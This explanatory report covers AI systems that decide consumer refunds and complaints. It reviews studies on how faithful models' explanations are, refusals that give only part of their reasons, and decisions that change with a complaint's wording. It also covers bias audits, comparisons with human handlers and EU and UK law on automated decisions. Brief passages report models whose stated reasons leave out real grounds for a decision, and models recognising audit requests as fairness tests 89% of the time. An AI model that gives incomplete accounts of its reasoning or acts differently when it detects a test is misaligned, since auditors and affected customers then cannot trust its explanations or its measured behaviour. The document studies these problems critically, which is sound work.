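A model's stated reasons still give some information about how it will decide similar cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make and explain yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted what each would decide in a slightly different case. Reading the explanation cut their wrong predictions by 11% to 37%. The model's own explanation also helped more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that it contains some information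 about the model's decisions that the other explanation lacks. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. A customer with a single refusal letter can't tell whether its explanation is misleading in this way.

A true explanation of a refusal can be useless if it leaves out another reason for the refusal. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) tested explanations of refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for US public housing. One family had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to bar it. Gemma 4 12B's explanation covered only the assets, so a family that acted on it and reapplied would have been refused again. Similarly, a buyer whose refund claim lacks a photograph and misses the deadline could waste time supplying the photograph if that is the only reason given.

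When several rules barred a request, the strongest models named enough of them in 92% to 99% of cases for a new application to succeed. Small open models did so in 23% to 70% of cases. Three AI judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct, but those ratings barely distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. When told to name every rule behind the refusal, the 14 open models with the most room to improve gave useful explanations 14 to 61 percentage points more often.

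Yao and colleagues' method can also be used to audit a refund decision that used past cases. A reviewer can rerun the claim several times without the past cases, and again with their recorded decisions switched. In the Steam dispute, a dozen runs would have shown that the refund depended on what somebody had recorded about three other customers.

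## The same complaint in different words

A decision can also depend on how the customer writes. One buyer writes, "base was cracked when it came, want my money back." Another writes, "The base was fractured on arrival and I would like to request a refund." They have the same kettle and the same photograph, so they should get the same result. Researchers test for this by rewording one complaint many times and comparing the AI adjudicator's decisions.

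### Disparity and arbitrariness

Disparity is an average difference between groups, for example if people who write formally get more money for the same claims. Arbitrariness is a different result for the same facts, whoever benefits. If *y*(*c*, *s*) is the award for complaint *c* in wording *s*, then

disparity = the average over all complaints of *y*(*c*, *A*) − *y*(*c*, *B*)

arbitrariness = the chance that *y*(*c*, *s*) and *y*(*c*, *t*) differ

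where *A* and *B* are wordings typical of two groups, and *s* and *t* are two wordings of the same complaint picked at random.

The awards in the table are invented. Four buyers have the same cracked 60-euro kettle and the same evidence, and two refund desks decide all four claims.

| | Plain writer 1 | Plain writer 2 | Formal writer 1 | Formal writer 2 | Plain average | Formal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
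| Desk A | €60 | €0 | €0 | €60 | €30 | €30 |
| Desk B | €50 | €50 | €60 | €60 | €50 | €60 |

Desk A passes a test for disparity even though two of the four buyers get nothing. Desk B fails that test but passes a test for arbitrariness that compares buyers who write in the same style. Desk B would fail the second test too if it compared buyers across styles, because any disparity means that some people get different results for the same facts. An auditor therefore needs several wordings in each style to separate the two problems.

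### Thirty-six versions of each complaint

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured both problems in three AI adjudicators. The complaints came from the public database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that forwards complaints to the financial firms they concern. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of place (urban, suburban and rural), two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. The instructions allowed changes to vocabulary, sentence structure and tone, but not to any fact, allegation or request.

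After exploring 2,000 complaints, Priest registered predictions and tested them once on 1,000 new complaints, rewritten into 72,000 versions. Each adjudicator chose between no action, a correction without payment, and money. Two of the adjudicators were the GPT models that had rewritten the complaints, and each decided the versions it had written. The third was Jev, a TypeSafe model that gives a probability for each remedy. Priest set Jev's cut-off so that it awarded money as often as the GPT model it was compared with.

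All three received a prompt stating that banks pay in about 3% of complaints. That figure is based on what firms reported doing and doesn't measure how often customers deserved payment. A different figure might have changed the results.

Older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, while place made no detectable difference. The largest gap on the 1,000 new complaints was with GPT-4o mini, which awarded money 0.47 percentage points more often when the style was college-educated. When Priest pooled all 3,000 complaints, the same model's gap between high-status and low-status styles was 0.84 points. This is small in absolute terms, but the model seldom awarded money, so low-status versions won it about 8% less often. A US screening rule for discrimination in hiring uses a threshold of a 20% shortfall, though smaller shortfalls can also matter under the rule.

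Individual complaints fared much worse. The last column of the table is calculated from the first two.

| System | Versions awarded money | Chance that two versions of a complaint get different decisions on money | Complaints whose 36 versions did not all get the same decision on money | If one version wins money, chance that another does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% | 22% |
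| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% | 28% |
| Jev | 8.6% or 11.4% | 2.6% to 3.3% | 10.0% to 12.6% | 11% to 19% |

The 3.8% figure sounds low mainly because most complaints win no money however they are worded. Of the complaints that won money from GPT-4o mini, more than one in five would have won none with another wording. The CFPB (2026) counted about 6.6 million complaints in 2025. If GPT-4o mini decided them all, its decision on money would differ between two wordings in about 250,000 cases.

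The group gaps stay small because most of these changes cancel out. If college and high-school versions disagree as often as any other pair, only the college version wins money in about 2.1% of complaints, and only the high-school version does in about 1.7%. Priest warns against dividing one measure by the other to decide which harm is worse, since the group gap counts only the net difference and the rate of changed decisions counts every change.

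For Jev, Priest could estimate where the variation between versions of a complaint came from. The writer's apparent age, place, education or status accounted for only 1.6% of it, counting only effects that appeared in both models' rewrites. The choice of rewriting model accounted for 47%, so customers who have a chatbot write their complaint might get a different result by choosing a different chatbot. Another 39% was mostly due to the particular paraphrase, and 12% came from randomness and the order in which the prompt listed the remedies.

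Some of the inconsistency occurs even when the wording is unchanged. When GPT-4o mini decided identical texts again on another day, it chose a different remedy 2.8% of the time. That figure counts switches among all three remedies, so we can't subtract it directly from the 3.8%.

### Did the facts stay the same?

A system that barely read the complaints would also show small gaps between groups. To rule this out, Priest had GPT-4o mini edit 200 complaints in two ways. One edit added a documented bank error with a dollar loss, and the other made the problem the customer's own mistake or something the customer had agreed to. GPT-4o mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often after the first edit than after the second. Across the three systems, the effect of these edits was 49 to 387 times as large as the largest style gap.

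The rewriting could also have altered facts by accident, so Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 compared all 36 versions of each of 40 complaints with the originals. Claude found a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of versions and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. The two seldom flagged the same versions, but both caught at least 98% of the deliberate edits. Leaving out every version that either model flagged, or whose dollar amounts didn't match the original, reduced GPT-4o mini's disagreement rate on these complaints only from 5.0% to 4.7%. Altered facts therefore explain little of that model's arbitrariness. For Jev, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that they played a larger role.

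The styles are stereotypes written by AI models, and real people's writing may have larger or smaller effects. Priest did not vary dialect, race, gender or whether English was the writer's first language. The study also could not show which decisions were right, because nobody had established what each customer deserved.

### Rewriting every complaint in one style

The gaps by education and status in GPT-4o mini's decisions seemed to come mainly from vocabulary, grammar, formality and politeness. Priest therefore tried having GPT-4o mini rewrite all 36 versions of 500 complaints in the same plain, polite and chronological English before the decision.

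After standardisation, GPT-4o mini's education gap fell by 94% and its status gap by 87% on a scale that counts no action as 0, a correction as 1 and money as 2. The gaps in how often it awarded money shrank less, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points for education and from 0.80 to 0.42 for status. A repeat on 100 complaints was too small to confirm the reductions. Jev had slightly favoured older and college-educated styles, but after standardisation it favoured younger and less educated ones by nearly as much.

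Rewriting complaints in a standard style did not make individual decisions detectably more consistent, probably because the standard version is just another wording. Having GPT-4o mini decide each complaint in three standard styles and taking the majority decision reduced its disagreement rate only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The rewriting can harm the customer too. At least one of the two checking models flagged a material change of fact in 6.5% of the standardised texts. Standardisation also made complaints less emotional, and distress can be a sign that a customer needs extra help. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* warns that automated systems may already miss signs of vulnerability. Priest recommends using the standardised text only for the automated decision and keeping the original for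 the record and for human review.

A firm could instead have its AI agent decide several wordings of each complaint and send the complaint to a person if the decisions differ. With GPT-4o mini, about 4% of complaints would go to a person if the firm used two wordings, and about 15% if it used all 36, which would take 36 times as many decisions as using one. Kwan and colleagues simulated a similar policy for Taobao's human juries, in which close cases went only to experienced jurors and clear ones only to beginners. In the simulation, this reduced the effect of jurors' bias towards their own side by 40% or more.

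### What can mislead an audit

Most audits of this kind change one feature, hold the rest constant and repeat the comparison over many cases. Researchers used this method to study people before they used it on AI. Psychologists in 1960 had people judge speakers who expressed the same content in different ways, and economists later sent employers matching job applications under different names. A good audit also gives the agent identical texts more than once, to measure randomness, and includes a known difference to check that the audit can detect one.

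In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Matching applications carried names that suggested different races and genders, and the models rated them, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four. With 36 planned comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance even if names had no effect. After the researchers corrected for this, none of the 36 differences remained significant.

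Names may still have had an effect despite that result. When the researchers planted a disparity of 0.50 in the triage rankings, their analysis estimated it at 0.48, but it could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. An earlier study had reported a penalty of 0.067 ranking positions. With extra data, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty that large in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

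Their audit also shows that this design can easily mislead. The models always ranked four applications equal when they differed only in names that suggested different races. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the equal rankings are weak evidence of fairness. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers therefore had to hide the comparison among applications of varying quality.

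The order in which applicants were listed mattered at least as much as race seemed to. Being listed first raised an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions on average. A marketplace that always shows its adjudicator the buyer's account before the seller's could have a similar problem, and an auditor can check by swapping the order of the two accounts.

Uneven samples can also mislead. In one part of the study, a change in the instructions seemed to create a penalty of 0.32 for Black names. But the two groups had received different applications, and the penalty shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared the same ones.

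Some audits look for problems without trying to measure how common they are. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, genders and political views in everyday situations. They replaced situations that produced little difference with new ones, ending with 506 that produced larger differences. A firm could use such a search to find weak points in a refund agent, but it could not report the number found as a rate of bias.

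The result also depends on how the audit signals identity. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small open models to complete sentences on sensitive subjects. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, failed to complete them 7.5 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were white. When the instruction was in African American English and did not mention race, the gap almost disappeared. Haq and Saldías also cite earlier research that found the opposite pattern, with models describing Black people favourably when race was explicit but judging speakers of the dialect harshly. A refund agent that ignores a stated identity could still react to dialect, so an audit needs to test both.

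### How human agents compare

People who handle complaints are not perfectly consistent either. *Racial Bias in Customer Service* analysed more than 57,000 complaints to US airlines on Twitter. Airlines answered Black customers less often than otherwise similar white customers, but there was no gap without a visual cue to the customer's race. According to the University of Pittsburgh, the complaints dated from 2014 and 2015, and the researchers found no such gap for Asian or Hispanic customers.

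Real customers differ in more than race, so some experiments use fictitious senders. Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, emailed simple questions to more than 19,000 US public services. Senders with Black-sounding names were almost 4 percentage points less likely to get an answer. Sovern, in *Report that Racial Bias Widespread in Customer Service*, quotes researchers who asked roughly 6,000 hotels for restaurant recommendations and also found discrimination in the replies.

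These studies measured replies rather than refunds, and people and AI systems may be biased in different directions. Financial firms take longer to answer CFPB complaints from older people and service members, according to *Older Americans and veterans wait longer for financial justice*, from USC Information Sciences Institute. But Priest's three AI systems slightly favoured older styles when choosing remedies.

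People respond to wording too. In an experiment reported in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), participants rated how likely real complaints were to win compensation, and the average rose from 2.8 to 3.5 out of 7 after ChatGPT had rewritten them. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) estimates from 1.1 million CFPB complaints that using a language model raised the chance of favourable relief by 6.9 percentage points. That is far larger than any of the group gaps in Priest's study, but a chatbot may also add a clearer request or a legal argument, which the rewrites in Priest's study were not supposed to do.

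Comparing complaints with the same content also misses some of the differences between what rich and poor customers submit. *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance* (Haendler and Heimer, 2021) found that complaints from low-income and African American areas were 30% less likely to end in financial restitution. Haendler and Heimer's later study of nearly two million complaints, *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025), found that customers with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and send documents. An AI adjudicator could treat every writing style equally and still pay richer customers more often because their files are stronger. A firm could narrow that gap by having the agent ask every customer what remedy they want and what documents they have.

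Comparisons of real outcomes are also difficult because studies appear to disagree about how much the firm matters. Haendler and Heimer found little evidence that differences between firms drive restitution, whereas *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) found that the company's identity was one of the strongest predictors of the outcome. Both findings could be true, since firms sell different products and attract different complaints.

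A fair comparison would give trained complaint handlers the same rewritten complaints as the AI, with several people deciding each version, and measure both disparity and arbitrariness. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether GPT-4o mini's 3.8% is better or worse than the rate for human handlers. Even equal rates might not be equally acceptable, because if many firms use the same model, a wording that fails at one may fail at all of them, whereas a customer who meets an unsympathetic human agent can try another agent.

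### Sellers and customers with a record

Priest's systems receive only the customer's side, but in a marketplace dispute the seller writes too. A well-written complaint that gains an advantage puts the seller at a disadvantage, so an audit should rewrite the seller's replies as well. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists length, tone and references to authority among the features that can sway a model's judgement. A large seller with prepared replies that quote the policy might benefit from all three against a buyer typing on a phone, while a sole trader working in a second language might lose to a buyer who uses a chatbot.

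The seller's name could also affect an agent's decision. In *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, models searched bank statements for deposits that could be of foreign origin. They selected deposits from companies with non-English names more often than deposits from companies with English names, by an average of 64.9 percentage points. A foreign-language name is some evidence of foreign origin, so this is not always a mistake. In a dispute over a broken kettle, though, the name is irrelevant to whether the seller is at fault, and a marketplace could test whether it affects the agent's decision by changing only the name.

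Purchase histories and fraud scores are harder to judge because they are sometimes relevant, as in the case of the eBay buyer with eight open claims about empty boxes. But firms can also treat customers differently for purely commercial reasons. *When Social Media Delivers Customer Service* (Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann, 2021) says that some call centres may give priority to customers with a higher expected business value.

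An experiment on service staff suggests how strongly a person's record can affect a model's judgment of them. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models on yes-or-no questions about 3,000 real calls, such as whether the employee had acknowledged the customer's concern. Changing the information about the employee's past performance while keeping the call the same caused the most reversals, up to 16.4%. Instructions to be fair helped only modestly.

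An auditor could likewise attach different customer histories to the same refund claim. If the result changes, the auditor still has to ask whether the history is evidence about this claim and who is harmed when it misleads. For example, a shop might score a long-standing customer's claim as 90% likely to be valid and a new customer's as 70%. With the 75% cut-off from the kettle example, the shop would pay the first and refuse the second, even if their photographs were identical. Even if the scores were accurate, 70 of every 100 new customers it refused would have valid claims. European data-protection law limits some decisions that rely on such scores.

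The record can also carry earlier arbitrary decisions into later cases. If a desk wrongly refused a buyer's claim last year because of an unlucky choice of words, and the fraud score counts refused claims, the buyer's next claim starts at a disadvantage however well they write it.

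## A refused refund under Article 22 of the GDPR

A buyer who is refused a refund because of a fraud score may have a legal right to have a person review the case. The right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data-protection law since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes about people without real human involvement, but only if the consequences are serious enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations bind national courts, has not ruled on whether refusing a consumer refund, large or small, is serious enough for Article 22 to apply.

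### What Article 22 requires

Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that the article prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person affected invokes the right.

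The Court reads "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The software doesn't have to be AI, because a fixed rule such as eBay's parcel-tracking check is automated processing too.

There are three exceptions. A firm may make a solely automated decision if

1. the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person,
2. EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or
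3. the person has explicitly consented.

Consent is a weak basis for automating refund decisions. It must be freely given, and a buyer has little choice if the shop won't consider a claim without it. A shop would more likely argue that deciding claims is part of performing the sales contract. But under guidelines that Europe's data-protection regulators adopted in 2018, automation isn't "necessary" if a less intrusive method would work as well. A shop with five claims a day could have an employee read them. A marketplace with millions of disputes has a better argument, though it could still automate approvals and leave refusals to people, which is how the Amazon staff member said the company's guarantee works.

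A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information a buyer might reveal when returning a medical device.

### Which sellers are covered

Article 22 protects human beings, whether or not they are consumers, but not companies. It therefore covers a private individual selling an old phone and a sole trader selling kettles. If the Irish trader in the kettle example is a sole trader, an automatic refund is a decision about two people, because it moves 60 euros from the trader to the buyer. The trader could then rely on Article 22 if the effect is serious enough.

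A limited company in the same position has no rights under the article. The owner of a one-person company would have to argue that the decision was about them as an individual, for instance because the marketplace had used their personal credit history. Two sellers with identical shops and losses can therefore have different rights because only one of them incorporated.

### How much human involvement is enough

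A firm can stay outside Article 22 by having a person take a real part in each decision. Under the regulators' guidelines, that person needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in April 2023, in cases that drivers in Britain and Portugal had brought against the ride-hailing firms Uber and Ola. Uber's software had flagged drivers for suspected fraud, and Uber had deactivated their accounts. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court did not, because Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications or knowledge and the drivers had had no chance to give their side. It found on the evidence that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, and so treated the deactivations as solely automated.

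In the Ola case, the court ordered the firm to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in automated decisions. Dutch rulings don't bind courts in other countries, but they show what a firm should expect to prove if it claims that people make its decisions.

A refund desk could easily fail this test. Suppose software recommends 10,000 refusals a month, and two employees who each work 150 hours a month confirm them. They have 1.8 minutes per case, which is enough to see that a claim is years too late, but not to watch a video and read both sides' messages. The Amsterdam court did not set a minimum time, and a quick check of a simple case can be meaningful. If the employees almost never disagree with the software, they may be approving its recommendations without checking them, or the recommendations may be good. The firm could find out by slipping in some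 cases with known errors and counting how many the employees catch.

### Is a refused refund serious enough?

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal status or rights. Under the regulators' guidelines, this includes effects on rights under a contract, such as its cancellation. A similarly significant effect is one that could seriously change a person's circumstances or choices, last a long time, or exclude them from something. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

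A buyer can argue that every refused refund has a legal effect, because the firm is deciding what the buyer gets under the contract. The Amsterdam District Court accepted a similar argument in 2021, when it held that Article 22 covered Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' pay because they affected the drivers' contractual right to payment. On this view, the size of the refund doesn't matter, because Article 22 requires only non-legal effects to be "significant".

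The shop would argue that its refusal changes nobody's rights. If the kettle was faulty, the buyer is still entitled to a remedy and can get one from a court. The shop has only disagreed, as any party to a contract may. This argument is weaker when a marketplace deducts a refund from a seller's balance, which closely resembles what Ola did. It is strongest when the refund was discretionary, such as when Steam reviews a request outside its usual refund limits, because the customer had no right to the money.

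If the shop is right that the refusal has no legal effect, the buyer has to show that the effect was significant in practice, which is difficult for a 40-euro refund. The loss is small, happens once and leaves the buyer free to shop elsewhere or dispute the card payment. But 40 euros can be a week's food for somebody on a low income, and the guidelines accept that the same processing can affect vulnerable people more. A Court of Justice case also began with a phone contract costing 10 euros a month, but it gives the buyer weak support because the Court did not examine whether the sum was large enough. A court that rejected the legal-effect argument would probably find that most 40-euro refusals fall outside Article 22.

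It is much easier to argue that Article 22 covers a refused refund of 2,000 euros. That is a month's pay for many households, and losing it could mean missing rent or borrowing. The buyer has the better case even if the shop argues that the loss is temporary because the buyer can go to a bank, a dispute body or a court. Someone refused credit online can also apply to another lender, and the GDPR's preamble still treats that refusal as significant. However, there is no fixed sum at which a refused refund becomes significant.

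Someone whose account is closed for "refund abuse" has the strongest claim of the three. Closing the account normally ends a contract, which the guidelines give as an example of a legal effect. A buyer may also lose access to stored credit or digital purchases, and a seller may lose their income, as Uber's drivers did. Ending the contract is still a legal effect even if buyers can shop elsewhere, though having alternatives could make the practical effect less significant.

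### A fraud score that several shops use

The last example is a firm that scores buyers for refund fraud and sells the scores to shops. The SCHUFA judgment is the closest precedent. A lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-information agency. When OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. Hesse's data-protection regulator rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ went to court in Wiesbaden.

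The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. On that basis, the Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when starting, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in legal protection for people like OQ, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

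The same gap exists with refund-fraud scores. A shop might know only that a buyer scored 31 out of 100, while the firm that produced the score would say it never refused anyone a refund. But the ruling concerned scores that estimate people's ability to pay their debts, and the Court of Justice has not extended it to ones that estimate whether a buyer is lying.

If the ruling extends that far, its effect depends largely on how each shop uses the score. A shop that automatically refuses every claim below a cut-off clearly draws strongly on it. A shop that uses a low score only to choose which claims an employee examines probably doesn't, as long as the employee really decides. Many shops would fall in between because their software combines the score with delivery records and photographs.

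A shared score can also affect a buyer more than any single refusal. A buyer who loses 40 euros at one shop can go to another, but that doesn't help if the next five shops buy the same score. Exclusion from several shops is closer to what the guidelines call significant. The scoring firm may also find it hard to rely on the contract exception, because the buyer's contract is with the shop.

### What an explanation must contain

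People subject to a decision covered by Article 22 can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The Court of Justice explained what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile operator had refused a 10-euro phone contract to a customer known as CK because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-information firm, had rated CK's finances as too weak in an automated assessment. CK won an order for an explanation, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing it concluded that the firm had already disclosed enough.

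The Court held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that a firm could show how far a change in the personal data would have changed the result. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. The firm can't simply refuse, even if explaining a fraud score might help people cheat the system.

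The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, but it applies only to AI systems listed as high-risk. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, but not those that make a shop's ordinary refund decisions.

The following notice is an invented example for a buyer who says a 2,000-euro laptop never arrived. The shop's software estimates the chance that a claim is valid and pays automatically if the estimate is 40% or higher.

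| Sentence in the notice | What it does |
|---|---|
| "Our software refused your 2,000-euro refund claim on 3 December, and no employee took part in the decision." | Tells the buyer that Article 22 may apply |
| "It used the courier's location record, the delivery photograph and the four missing-parcel claims you made with us in the past year." | Identifies the personal data, so that the buyer can spot mistakes |
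| "From these it estimated a 22% chance that the parcel did not reach you, and we pay automatically at 40% or more." | Explains the procedure and the result |
| "Your earlier claims lowered the estimate most: with one earlier claim instead of four, it would have been 47% and we would have paid." | Shows how different data would have changed the result |
| "The location record also counted against you, but a different location alone would not have changed the decision." | Stops the buyer from wasting time on a point that can't win the case |
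| "Reply to this message if you want an employee to review the claim; they will see the whole file and can pay the refund." | Offers human intervention by someone with the power to change the outcome |
| "You can tell us what happened, correct our records or add evidence, such as a statement from a neighbour." | Lets the buyer give their point of view and contest the decision |
| "You can also complain to the data-protection authority or go to court." | Names remedies outside the shop |

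The first five sentences are meant to satisfy Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The ruling doesn't require a firm to put them in the refusal, because the case concerned information that CK had asked for. A firm normally has a month to answer such a request. The buyer needs the explanation to decide whether to ask for a review, and including it in the refusal saves the buyer that wait.

The notice also reveals the shop's cut-off. If the estimate had been 58% and the cut-off 75%, the notice would have shown that the shop refused a claim it thought was probably true, and the buyer could have used that against the shop.

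A shop that uses a language model to decide disputes can't safely produce such a notice by asking the model why it refused. The Court requires the shop to explain the principles *actually* applied, and the model's stated reasons may omit some of them. The shop would have to rerun the case without the buyer's earlier claims and report the result. If the decision changed when the software only reworded the complaint, an accurate explanation would have to include that too.

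A buyer whose 40-euro claim falls below the Article 22 threshold may have no right to this explanation. Article 15 still entitles them to a copy of their personal data, including any fraud score the shop holds. Some out-of-court bodies must offer human review regardless of how significant the decision is.

### The proposed change to Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify several EU data laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework (Digital Omnibus)* (2025) summarises the bill. It has not become law, so the current article still applies.

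The Commission's version states when firms may make automated decisions, rather than giving people a right not to be subject to them. It also lets a firm use the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the change replaces a prohibition with a conditional permission and gives firms much more discretion. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also describes the change as a move away from a general ban.

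The new opening words might matter less than these groups fear, because the three grounds for automation stay the same. But courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and a firm could argue that they should read conditions on a permission more generously. The change to the contract exception would affect refunds more directly. Today a buyer can argue that an automated refusal wasn't necessary because an employee could easily have read the claim. That argument would fail under the Commission's text, though the shop would still have to show why making the decision was necessary for the contract, and the buyer could still demand human intervention afterwards.

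The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, first rejected the whole change and then brought part of it back. Its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, deleted the amendment and left Article 22 as it was. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed this compromise. By 17 April, several governments had asked for a new text, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The new compromise kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions, but eased the contract exception in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law.

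A further draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), followed on 21 May. Under its recital, a firm may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. The draft article keeps the right to human intervention, to give one's point of view and to contest the decision. Small businesses with simple customer relationships would get some relief from the duty to tell customers how they use personal data, but not if they make automated decisions under Article 22.

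The drafts also affect companies that sell on marketplaces. The Commission wanted to repeal the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which gives business sellers, incorporated or not, some protections against platforms. The April compromise would keep the regulation's rules on terms and conditions, ranking and differentiated treatment indefinitely, and repeal other articles in stages.

Government ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Council announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). The agreed text is 179 pages long, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). It replaces the spring drafts, so the governments will take its wording on Article 22 into the talks rather than the wording from May.

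Those talks can't start until the European Parliament has a position. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The joint draft is a proposal from the lawmakers leading the work, and the Parliament has not voted on it. Members have since tabled over 1,000 amendments on data protection and electronic privacy, which the privacy group noyb analysed in its *Ranking*. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's camps were still far apart in early October.

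Rudl expects the Parliament to settle its position in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). EU leaders had called for agreement on the pending simplification bills by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), but this bill will miss that date. The Commission continues to defend its approach, and in November Commissioner Michael McGrath said that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

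### The United Kingdom's rules

The UK has already made a change like the one the Commission proposed, and it goes further in one respect. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A firm may now automate a significant decision without showing that it fits one of the three exceptions. The firm still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and tighter limits still apply to sensitive data.

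| | Basic rule | Is automation ruled out because a person could decide as well? |
|---|---|---|
| Current EU law | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Possibly, if the firm relies on the contract exception |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Allowed on three grounds | No |
| Council draft, May 2026 | Prohibited, with three exceptions | No |
| UK law | Generally allowed, with limits for sensitive data | No |

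The safeguards are close to the EU's. If the refusal counts as significant, a British shop that automatically refuses a 2,000-pound refund must give the buyer information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. As under Article 22, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, so it is as unclear under the Act as in the EU whether a refused 40-pound refund qualifies.

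The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Human involvement is therefore less likely to count as meaningful if an employee refuses a claim mainly because the buyer has a bad fraud score than if the employee examines the photographs and delivery records.

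The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, had taken a similar position before the Act. Its guidance on AI says that reviewers should actively weigh and interpret a system's recommendation, consider all the available information and have the authority to go against the recommendation, rather than routinely apply it. A desk that allows 1.8 minutes for each case would have trouble meeting that standard for all but the simplest claims.

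British buyers are in a weaker position when the decision rests on an outside firm's score. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings came after Britain left the EU, so British courts may take them into account but don't have to follow them. A scoring firm could still argue that only the shop makes a decision, and a British court could agree.

Britain could settle the question of small refunds faster than the EU. The Act lets the government specify by regulation whether a particular kind of decision has a similarly significant effect. Ministers could therefore bring refused refunds within the rules, or declare that refusing a small refund has no such effect, without waiting for a buyer to sue over a 40-pound refund.

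## Human review in Europe's out-of-court consumer bodies

A buyer whose 40-euro claim is too small for Article 22 can still take a business seller to an ADR entity, an approved body that settles consumer disputes outside court. From 20 September 2028, an ADR entity that uses software to help decide a dispute will have to tell both sides in advance and let either side have a person review the outcome, however small the sum.

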